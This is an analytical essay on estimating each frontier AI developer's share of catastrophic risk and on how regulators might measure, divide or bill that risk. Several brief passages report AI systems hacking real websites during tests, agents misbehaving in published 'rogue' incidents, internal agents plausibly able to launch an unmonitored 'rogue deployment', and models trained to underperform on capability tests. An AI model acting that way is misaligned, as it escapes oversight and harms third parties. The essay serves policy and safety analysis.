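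Forecasts of biological risk vary even more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. A quarter of the forecasts were at or below 0.005 percent, and a quarter were at or above 1 percent.

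Suppose AI misuse accounted for all of that risk, loss of control carried a risk of 0.5 percent, and accidents were negligible. C's overall share would then be 1 percent on the low forecast and 67 percent on the high one. Better data on C's users or computing power would not narrow that range.

### A large share of a small risk

C's share of the misuse risk may matter little if the misuse risk is small. The largest published trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work gives some reason to think it was small in mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

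Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocking by those filters cannot explain the weak results. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial does not rule out that AI helped. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the procedures. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

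Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and the post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and comes sooner. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent on computer-based tasks, where practical skill matters less. On the other hand, the laboratory trial supplied the materials and equipment, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

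After learning the results, the forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If AI misuse accounts for half of the lower figure, C's share comes to about 0.1 percentage points. If the loss-of-control risk is 0.5 percent, A's 54 percent share of it comes to 0.27 points. A therefore adds almost three times as much to the total risk as C, even though C accounts for nearly all of the misuse risk and A for only about half of the loss-of-control risk. C's risk could still deserve attention first if it were easier to reduce, for example by delaying the release of its weights.

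New evidence could put C ahead of A. Parry and colleagues also asked what the outbreak risk would be if a later trial found that people with AI succeeded five times as often as people without it. The median answer was 0.7 percent, up from 0.3 percent. If AI misuse caused the whole increase, C would account for about 0.4 percentage points.

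## What outsiders can observe and estimate

The figures for developers A, B, C and D were invented. To replace them with real ones, an analyst would need to know each developer's compute, how much people use its models, how capable the models are, how often its safeguards fail, how it uses AI internally, and how many copies of its models run outside its control.

| Input | Who knows it | What the public can see | What California and New York require | Size of the error |
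|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The developer and its cloud suppliers | Estimates from power, spending and chip sales | No figure | 10 to 64 percent, depending on the developer |
| Use | The developer and the cloud firms that resell its models | Totals that companies choose to announce | No figure | Small for all users, unknown for attackers |
| Capability | The developer and the testers it admits | Test scores of released models | Summaries of risk assessments | Months for released models, unknown for private ones |
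| Safeguards | The developer, in part | Written policies and outsiders' attacks on released models | A published policy and summaries of assessments | Tenfold or more for strong filters |
| Internal deployment | The developer, in part | What the company volunteers | Regular summaries sent to the state | Unknown |
| Downstream copies | Nobody | Download counts | No figure | Unknown |

### What companies have to disclose

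Under California's SB 53 (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12), a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

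Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Companies of any size may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act uses much of the same language as California's SB 53 but is stricter about accidents. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and New York can charge $3 million for repeat violations. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent than the penalties.

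New York's definition of an incident is narrow. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, so many near misses would go unreported. From 2028 the state's new oversight office will publish incident information only in anonymised and aggregated form, so readers might learn the total for a year but not how many incidents happened at each company. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it may be able to ask for figures on compute and use without a new law.

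The European Union's AI Act relies more on confidential disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that developers make similar disclosures directly to European regulators, while California makes them publish. Annex XI of the Act requires developers to record the computing power used to train a model in their technical documentation. Training a model takes only a small part of a developer's computing power, but neither American law requires even that figure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself and to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission may therefore be better able than anyone else to compare developers, but the public could not check its comparison.

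CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in these laws and in bills in other American states, that companies should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. But these frameworks set out procedures rather than the quantities needed to calculate a share of risk.

The quantities in stock-market filings are sums of money. Anthropic's filing gave its compute bill for half a year, and an analyst has to guess the price per chip to convert that into capacity. Google's and Meta's accounts do not show how many chips their AI laboratories get. According to Nvidia's annual report, one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting chips from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI is almost certain that this company is OpenAI, but could not tell from the wording whether the amount was more than 10 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

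### The error in a share of compute

Outsiders know more about compute than about any other input, but their estimates still have large errors. OpenAI had 28 percent of the five big American developers' compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Epoch AI also gives a range for each developer that it thinks has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure.

| Developer | Low end (H100-equivalents) | High end (H100-equivalents) |
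|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,251,000 | 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,008,000 | 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 842,000 | 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 606,000 | 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 551,000 | 700,000 |

OpenAI's share is smallest if OpenAI is at the low end of its interval and the other four are at the high ends of theirs. It is largest in the opposite case. In thousands of H100-equivalents:

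lowest share = 1,251 / (1,251 + 2,549 + 1,717 + 1,638 + 700) = 16%

highest share = 2,185 / (2,185 + 1,008 + 842 + 606 + 551) = 42%

The ends of the 16 to 42 percent range are what OpenAI's share would be if all five estimates were badly wrong in whichever direction moves it furthest, so the range is not a 90 percent interval. Each true figure has about a 5 percent chance of lying beyond a given end of its interval. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five lie beyond the ends used for the lowest share is about 1 in 3 million. A rough calculation on the same assumption gives a 90 percent interval of about 21 to 35 percent for OpenAI's share.

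The errors are probably not fully independent. If Epoch AI has misjudged how long new chips take to install, several estimates are wrong in the same direction and the shares hardly change. But if it has credited Google DeepMind with chips that Google rents to Anthropic, its estimate for Google DeepMind is too high and its estimate for Anthropic is too low.

The range widens again when the analyst estimates risk from compute. If risk rises with the square of compute, OpenAI's share of the five companies' risk is 11 percent in one of the same two extreme cases and 67 percent in the other. Neither range accounts for uncertainty about whether to count the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, or about which other companies to include in the total.

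OpenAI could easily remove some of this uncertainty by saying whether the 1.9 gigawatts it disclosed include the power for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI allows a 10 percent chance that they do. In that case, OpenAI's computers draw less power than Epoch AI assumed, by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7.

### Tests that no longer register progress

Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model. For an unreleased one, they depend on what the developer tells them, and the developer may not have good measurements either. For example, Axios reported that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, called the unreleased Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks and disclosed that staff use it heavily, together with Mythos 5, for programming, agentic work and producing data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

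Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments because its most concrete tests were saturated, meaning they no longer registered improvements. If one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and the next solves 98, the second might be slightly better or vastly better, and the test has no harder tasks to show which. Saturation affects the strongest models first, and these models matter most for deciding which developer is ahead.

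METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's models had saturated most of its autonomy tests by February. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Even if all 16 had said that it could not, and were a random sample of the staff, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could have disagreed.

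METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but a reader could not have known that from the evidence it gave.

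Risk reports also go out of date. thezvi notes that the August report covers events only up to July 15, a month before publication. Model 2 was about a month ahead on a general index, so a rival may have closed a lead like that by the time outsiders read about it.

The report's choice of threats also limits what a reader can infer. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the August report's three threat models, which are misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. thezvi finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among them. An analyst who relied only on the report to estimate Anthropic's share of the risk would assign no risk to cyberattacks.

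### What developers do not know about themselves

Developers find it hard to judge their rivals' safeguards, and they can also be wrong about their own. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, says that Anthropic changed an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one because its filters had lapsed for eleven months. In another case, thezvi reports, models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic found out only when incidents at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

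Outside testers can find weak safeguards more easily than they can confirm strong ones. If they try 100 attacks on a model and all of them fail, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they would need to try about 3,000 attacks without a single success. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they had thought of.

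Use is also hard to measure. A developer knows how many accounts it has and how many it has banned for misuse, but not how many attackers it missed. For open models, nobody knows even the number of users. Download counts are an unreliable measure because one person may download a model and offer it to thousands, while one company may download it a thousand times for its own servers.

Evaluators can learn much more if companies give them access to internal models and private information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assesses the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, drawing on private information about how the companies used them. It concludes that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without people knowing.

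The assessment is the best evidence so far that an outsider can study several rivals' private models at the same time. However, METR's summary gives the finding for AI companies as a group, so it is more useful for estimating the total risk than for dividing it among developers. The four companies also don't include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. If evaluators publish findings only about the companies that give them access, a company can avoid an unfavourable comparison by refusing access.

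### Estimating risk with expert judgement

Even with all the inputs, an analyst would still need a way to turn them into a probability or an amount of harm. In December 2025, SaferAI published the most detailed attempt, a six-step method by Murray and colleagues, who tested it most thoroughly on cyberattacks.

1. Choose the scenarios. Their categories of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they select a few that represent the rest.
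2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these four factors for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve the test's tasks up to a given difficulty.
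6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, many times over, to get a range for the total damage.

Suppose 100 criminals each make 5 attempts a year, 10 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of criminals, the attempts per criminal and the success rate by a fifth each, and the damage per success by a tenth, the total rises to $190 million. These modest increases nearly double the harm because the factors multiply. Errors multiply too, so an expert who overestimates each of the four factors by 50 percent will get a total about five times too high.

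The method includes some checks on the experts, who give a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess, then discuss and revise their answers. Murray and colleagues also secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities that they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and covered only attacks without AI, for which historical records exist.

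Estimates of what AI adds are much less certain. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine experts estimated values for one of the paper's nine scenarios. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the hypothetical model became more capable, so the estimates are least certain for the most dangerous models.

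Language models playing the part of experts estimated the risk in the other scenarios. In the scenario that people had also estimated, the models predicted less risk than people did and were more certain. Overall, the results indicated that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The study's Shapley calculation covers the four factors, not developers. Entering each company's test scores to estimate its share would give two companies with the same score the same risk. The experts assume that attackers have full access to the model, so the scores don't reflect a company's safeguards or how many attackers would choose its model. The analyst would have to estimate both separately.

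Saturation is a problem here too, because the method needs tests on which the best models still score well below the maximum. Murray and colleagues chose their tests partly because they met this condition, but a test may stop meeting it within a year.

### Companies that publish more look worse

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A company that had published none would look safer in a count of published cases, but it might only be disclosing less.

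Suppose one company has 40 incidents in a year and publishes half of them, while another has 80 and publishes 5 percent. The public sees 20 incidents at the first company and 4 at the second. The first company seems to account for 83 percent of the total, although its true share is a third.

How hard a company looks for problems has the same effect. Nobody would have counted Anthropic's 141,006 test runs if the company had not gone back to check. thezvi took the August report as mildly good news despite its alarming contents, because Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it didn't have to. That judgment depended on the assumption that Anthropic had not left out the worst. Readers have to make a similar assumption about every company, and they have the least evidence for it when a company publishes nothing.

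Auditors could estimate how many incidents a company misses by secretly staging, say, 20 harmless ones and counting how many its monitoring catches. If it catches 15 of them and also finds 30 real incidents, the total number of real incidents is probably about 40. This method works only if the staged incidents are as hard to detect as the real ones, and a capable model that was trying to hide would be harder to detect.

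### What happens when money depends on the measure

If a regulator charges companies according to their shares of the risk, they will try to lower the number used to calculate the charge, and the cheapest way to do that may not reduce the risk. With a levy on compute, a developer could have a cloud partner serve its models and leave those chips out of its own total. With a levy on users, it could report its weekly or monthly count, whichever is lower, or sell through other companies' apps. If the levy depends on tests of dangerous abilities, it could train a model to do badly on those tests.

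A charge for each reported incident would be worse still. At $10 million per incident, a company that finds 30 a year would pay $300 million, and it could save most of that by dismissing the people who look for them. New York's law instead penalises companies for failing to report an incident rather than for having one. But a company that doesn't look for incidents will have few to report, so a duty to report needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

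Companies can also change the measure itself. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a company's own danger threshold but seemed harmless, the company would rewrite the threshold or find a way around it. Using several measures makes this harder. If a developer moves its chips to a partner, its compute figure will fall, but its revenue and its models' test scores will stay the same, and a regulator could investigate the mismatch.

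### Which audits and reports would help most

Illinois has gone furthest towards outside checks. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires the leading laboratories to have independent auditors confirm each year that they follow their own safety frameworks. New York removed a similar requirement from its law during negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Such audits could find lapses like Anthropic's missing filters, but they would not show how much risk remains, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

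California's audits are still voluntary. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the state will approve independent auditors, and that a company that is later sued can point to their work. In September the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification, on auditors who work inside the companies, and on wider incident reporting.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California needs better evaluations and enough information about serious incidents. They see the purpose of SB 53 as collecting evidence on which to base later laws. Two contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, but its recommendation would bring both companies more scrutiny.

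The easiest improvement would be a standard report on compute use. At the end of each quarter, every large developer would tell a regulator how many chips it was using for research and how many for serving customers, listing chips run by partners separately. The regulator could keep these figures confidential and publish only each developer's share, rounded to the nearest 5 percent. That would replace the range of 16 to 42 percent with one number and reveal little that rivals could use.

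Better compute figures would do little to improve estimates of misuse, because the uncertainty about safeguards is far greater. The high end of Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's compute is 1.75 times the low end. A filter that has stopped all 100 test attacks might have a true failure rate of 3 percent or 0.1 percent, a thirtyfold difference. Auditors should therefore spend most of their effort on running the same attacks against every developer's models and looking for routes that have no filters.

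To estimate the risk of loss of control, outsiders most need access like METR's, repeated on a fixed schedule and extended to every developer near the frontier. Evaluators would need access to the strongest internal models, records of what those models do, and new tests that the models have not saturated. If they reported their findings for each company, at least to a regulator, someone could begin to compare the developers' risks.

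Incident reports would be more useful if they covered near misses and stated how much activity the company had monitored. Ten incidents in a million hours of agents' work is a far lower rate than ten in a thousand hours. Even without naming companies, a regulator could publish these rates to show whether the industry as a whole was becoming safer.

None of this would reveal much about downstream copies. Companies that host open models for others could report how much people use each one, but nobody could count the copies on private computers. The last good chance to measure the danger from those copies is before the developer publishes the weights.

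## Combined scores and dividing a tolerable total

With better reports, a regulator would have several figures for each developer, such as its compute, its number of users and how often its safeguards fail. The regulator could keep these figures separate or merge them into one score. Bank regulators merge theirs, and since 2011 they have used the scores to list the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system. Banks on the list must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses.

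### How regulators score banks

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international banking standards, sets out the method. It uses 13 indicators in five categories: size, activity across borders, links with other financial institutions, complexity, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. Each category counts for 20 percent. For each indicator:

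indicator score = (the bank's amount / the total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores. Regulators score each banking group as a whole, so a bank can't lower its score by splitting into subsidiaries.

In an older version of the chapter, the Basel Committee calculates scores for an invented bank. The bank scores 250 for size, 208 for links, 392 for complexity and 63 for cross-border activity. It would score 837 for being hard to replace, mostly because it holds a fifth of the assets that banks in the sample look after for customers, but the rules cap this category at 500. The five scores average 283, and would average 350 without the cap.

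The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* converts scores into capital requirements in steps. The table's last column shows how many banks were on each step in November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (第一财经, 2026).

| Score | Extra capital (% of risk-weighted assets) | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0 | 5 |
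| 430–529 | 2.5 | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5 | 0 |

If a bank reaches the top step, the Committee will add a higher one, so that even the largest bank has a reason not to grow. Supervisors can override a score only in exceptional cases.

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The extra capital then makes failure less likely. A well-run bank gets the same score as a reckless one with the same business, so the score is not a share of the risk. A score based on AI developers' compute and users would have the same limitation. It could show whose mistakes would do the most damage, and therefore who should take the most precautions, but a developer couldn't lower it by improving its safeguards.

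The Committee also considered modelling each bank's contribution to the risk of a crisis, as Tarashev and colleagues did with Shapley shares. It chose indicators instead because it thought such models were at a very early stage and might miss some of the ways a bank matters.

### What critics say about the scores

Little evidence supports the equal weights. Busch, Cappelletti and colleagues (2021), in *How useful is market information for the identification of G-SIBs?*, used share prices to estimate how much worse the whole system's losses become when a particular bank is in distress, then worked out which indicators best explained the differences between banks. Cross-border activity received a weight of 43 percent and size 27 percent, instead of 20 percent each. But the new weights produced scores similar to the official ones, because a bank that is high on one indicator tends to be high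 on the others.

A small company that publishes its model weights can be low on compute and users but high on misuse risk, so its combined score could change a great deal depending on how much importance AI regulators give each factor.

Indicators with equal weights can also have unequal influence on a combined score. Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2017) point out that when regulators add up unadjusted indicators, those that vary most between banks have the most influence. Suppose that AI developers' shares of compute range from 10 to 30 percent and their shares of users from 1 to 61 percent. In an equally weighted average of the two, compute can separate developers by at most 10 points and users by at most 30. Benoit and colleagues would divide each category by its spread. That would remove the imbalance, but it would also make a 20-point lead in compute count as much as a 60-point lead in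 users, which seems wrong if the harm comes from ordinary use.

They also criticise the cap, because the invented bank could double the assets it looks after without raising its score. An earlier paper, *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring* (Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon, 2016), estimated that bias in the method had reduced some banks' required capital by more than €20 billion.

Raising capital requirements in steps creates another problem, because a bank with a trillion dollars of risk-weighted assets needs $5 billion more capital if its score rises from 329 to 330. Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, recommended that the United States use steps a fifth as large. They also recommended averaging some indicators over the year, since banks can shrink their figures for the day regulators measure them.

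A more basic difficulty is that each indicator score is a share of a total, so no score would change if every bank doubled in size. Scores can also move for reasons a bank doesn't control. Benoit and colleagues found that JPMorgan significantly reduced its indicators between 2014 and 2015, but a stronger dollar cancelled the effect on its score. The United States also uses a method with fixed coefficients, under which a bank's score doesn't depend on its rivals, but requirements under that method rose gradually as the economy grew. AI computing power grows much faster than banks do, so fixed coefficients would soon put every large developer on the top step, while relative scores wouldn't reflect the growth at all.

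Despite these flaws, the scores may have changed how banks behave. *Playing it safe* reports that the listed banks' systemic importance has fallen on average since the rules began, including relative to other banks.

### The European Union's list without weights

The European Union's AI Act takes a looser approach. Besides setting a compute threshold, it lets the European Commission designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk based on several criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the list, which includes the number of parameters (the trained numbers in the model), the quality or size of the training data, the computing power used in training, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and the number of users. The Act gives none of these criteria a fixed weight, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment".

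This avoids false precision, because the Commission wouldn't have to decide how many users equal a given amount of compute. A model could qualify because it is unusually capable or because very many people use it. The disadvantage is that a developer can't calculate in advance whether its model will qualify, as a bank can. According to a guide to the Act by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

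The Commission can also update the criteria, but it may not do so soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and work on the systemic-risk criteria among the things to set aside. In any case, the criteria only determine a yes-or-no result for a model. Somebody would have to choose weights to rank developers or divide a charge between them.

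### How weights decide a ranking

Two invented developers, Elm and Fir, show how much this choice matters. Elm has more compute and Fir has more users.

| | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute (%) | 65 | 30 |
| Share of users (%) | 20 | 50 |
| Sum, with equal weights | 42.5 | 40 |
| Sum, with 40% on compute and 60% on users | 38 | 42 |
| Square root of the product | 36.1 | 38.7 |

Elm ranks first with equal weights, but Fir overtakes it once the weight on compute falls below about 46 percent. Nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether the right weight is 40 or 50 percent, so the ranking reflects the judgment of whoever chose the weights more than it reflects any difference between Elm and Fir.

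The last row multiplies the two shares instead of adding them. Fir then comes first, even though both shares count equally, because multiplication favours a developer whose shares are closer together.

Multiplication has a larger effect when one figure is close to zero. Suppose Elm withdraws its product and uses its model only for its own research. With no users, its multiplied score is zero, although the model could still escape Elm's control. An added score would still give Elm 32.5 points for its compute. But adding can also mislead, because a company with a billion users and a model that only corrects spelling would get a high score. Multiplying its users by a measure of dangerous capability would rightly bring the score close to zero.

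Whether to add or multiply scores depends on how the harm happens. If a pathway needs several things at once, such as a capable model, an attacker with access and a failed safeguard, an analyst should multiply their scores, then add the results for separate pathways. A merged score that ignores this difference is good enough for deciding which developers to inspect first, but not for measuring a developer's share of the risk.

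If a filter has stopped every test attack, entering its failure rate as zero would reduce its developer's misuse score to zero. Using the highest failure rate consistent with the test results would be safer.

### Risk caused and risk allowed

Regulators might use shares to divide a tolerable total risk among developers. Suppose a society accepts a 100 in a million chance of an AI catastrophe each year and divides it among the five big American developers by compute. On Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI would be allowed 28 in a million and SpaceXAI 10. The developer with the most compute would be allowed the most risk, and it could raise its allowance by buying more chips.

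It is a mistake to treat an estimate of how much risk a developer causes as a decision about how much it is allowed to cause, because the two can be very different. The next table adds a third developer, Hazel, to Elm and Fir. Hazel has only 5 percent of the compute, but its safeguards are poor and it causes more than half of the risk. Together the three developers cause twice the tolerable total. All figures are chances in a million per year.

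| Developer | Risk caused now | Allowed, by compute | Allowed, equally | Allowed, by benefit | Allowed, by present risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 60 | 65 | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| Fir | 20 | 30 | 33 | 60 | 10 |
| Hazel | 120 | 5 | 33 | 10 | 60 |

Dividing the tolerable total in proportion to present risk, so that every company has to halve its own, gives Hazel a larger allowance than Fir because Hazel has been less careful. Equal division avoids this and is easy to explain, but it gives a company with a million customers the same allowance as one with a billion, and it can encourage companies to split to gain extra allowances.

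Dividing by benefit has a better justification, because people usually accept a danger for the benefit that comes with it, but it requires measuring that benefit. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators took aviation as a model of good safety, calculated how much benefit the industry produced for each death it risked, and applied the same ratio to ships. The regulators used company revenue to estimate the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

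In an auction, the developers' bids would reveal how much an allowance is worth to them. Suppose the government sells 100 permits, each for a risk of one in a million. Hazel can cut its risk from 120 in a million to 20 in a million for $1 million per permit saved, while Elm and Fir would have to spend $5 million per permit. If the price settles at $3 million, Hazel improves its safeguards and buys 20 permits, Elm buys 60 and Fir buys 20. The safety work costs $100 million. Under equal division, Hazel would have to cut its risk by 87 in a million and Elm by 27 in a million, at a total cost of about $220 million, and Fir would leave part of its allowance unused.

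An auction is therefore the cheapest of these ways to meet the limit, but the permits go to whoever expects to profit most from them. A developer that hopes to win a race to very powerful AI might outbid everyone else, even if the public would gain little from its winning. An auction also needs a reliable figure for each developer's risk. If inspectors can't tell a risk of 20 from a risk of 120, Hazel could buy 20 permits and leave its risk at 120.

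Whichever rule sets the allowances, they should be upper limits that developers are not entitled to use in full. Under the benefit rule, Fir could triple its risk and stay within its limit. British nuclear regulation addresses this problem by defining two levels of risk, one it calls unacceptable and a much lower one it calls broadly acceptable. Between them, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

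Regulators must also decide whether to divide the total by type of danger. Koessler and colleagues report that American rocket launches used to face three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 the regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. A launch with a debris risk of 40 in a million and no other danger would have failed the old test but passes the new one, although the total allowed is about the same. A single limit for each AI developer would similarly let the developer reduce whichever risk is cheapest to reduce. A single limit shared by all developers would be riskier, because one developer could use it up and leave nothing for the rest.

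### Whether to state the limit as a probability

All these schemes assume that a society can state a tolerable risk as a number. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in doing so. A limit on the probability of harm addresses what people care about, while a limit on compute or capabilities may catch harmless models. Regulators can compare a cyberattack with a biological one in the same units, so that companies don't spend heavily on one danger and neglect a larger one. Setting the number in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And a company can choose how to meet the limit, so the rule doesn't lock in today's safety methods.

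However, the estimates are very unreliable, and a strict limit gives companies a reason to make them too low. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as planning an attack and obtaining the materials, so that no assessor can steer the final figure. They also acknowledge that a general-purpose technology has consequences its makers can't foresee and may not be responsible for, so regulators would have to specify which harms count.

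People also disagree about what total is tolerable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite from different industries and countries range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. In the table above, changing the rule for dividing the total changes Hazel's allowance by a factor of 12 at most, so the size of the total could matter far more than how regulators divide it.

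Koessler and colleagues think such estimates shouldn't yet settle a decision. That seems right for a total, and even more so for one developer's share, because it is also difficult to separate that developer's risk from another's. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line, and advise leaving a margin of safety. If a developer's allowance is 20 in a million and its risk could be anywhere from 2 to 200 in a million, a regulator could require the top of the range to be below the limit. The developer would then have to become safer or produce better evidence, either of which would be useful.

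### Sharing the bill

A share can also determine who pays after a catastrophe. No AI company could pay for the worst disasters; the coronavirus pandemic, for comparison, cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the company that caused the disaster pay what it can, and that the other frontier companies pay the rest in proportion to their "riskiness". A formula would estimate riskiness from quantities such as compute, number of parameters and revenue from AI products. The proposal is modeled on American funds through which insurers cover an insolvent competitor's obligations.

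The weights also affect how much each developer owes. Suppose Hazel causes $1 trillion of damage and can pay only $50 billion. If the formula used compute alone, Elm would owe $650 billion and Fir $300 billion. If it used revenue alone and Fir earned twice as much as Elm, Fir would owe $633 billion and Elm $317 billion.

Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, which would give them a reason to be careful. But the three quantities named in the proposal measure size. Fir could halve the failure rate of its filters and still owe the same. The formula would need a measure of safeguards to work as Friedman intends.

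The more original part of the proposal is the incentive it gives rivals. If Elm might have to pay for Hazel's mistakes, it has a reason to share safety tools with Hazel and press Hazel to use them. This would work best if the companies could inspect one another, and would work poorly with a foreign developer that American courts couldn't reach.

One objection is that Hazel might take more risks if others will pay. Friedman's main answer is that Hazel would still lose everything it had before the others paid anything. Today the victims bear whatever a bankrupt company can't pay, and a company's rivals are in a better position than its victims to make it act carefully. Friedman concedes that bankrupting a developer could be harmful if it were close to a safety breakthrough or if a less careful company bought what was left of it. The law could instead make the others pay for harm above a fixed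 sum, and treat their payments as loans to the responsible company.

### Ten developers below the line

Developers whose individual risks are small can together exceed the tolerable total, though some may argue that their own share is too small to need a justification. Suppose regulators exempt any developer whose risk is below 20 in a million a year. Ten developers with a risk of 15 in a million each would all be exempt, but their combined risk would be 150 in a million, which is 50% above the tolerable total of 100.

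Banks must hold extra capital if they score at least 130, which represents 1.3 percent of the sample's activity. If the sample consisted of 78 identical banks, each would score 128 and none would reach the cutoff, even though together they would make up the entire system. They would then face the extra requirement only if supervisors used their power to add banks by judgement. A cutoff defined as a share can't limit the total, because the same share allows a larger amount as the total grows.

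Other industries ignore very small risks. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a yearly risk of death below one in a million per plant to be broadly acceptable. Ten nuclear plants in different parts of the country mostly endanger different people, so someone who lives beside one faces little extra risk from the other nine. But ten AI developers whose systems could each cause a global catastrophe endanger the same people, so everyone faces the combined risk from all ten.

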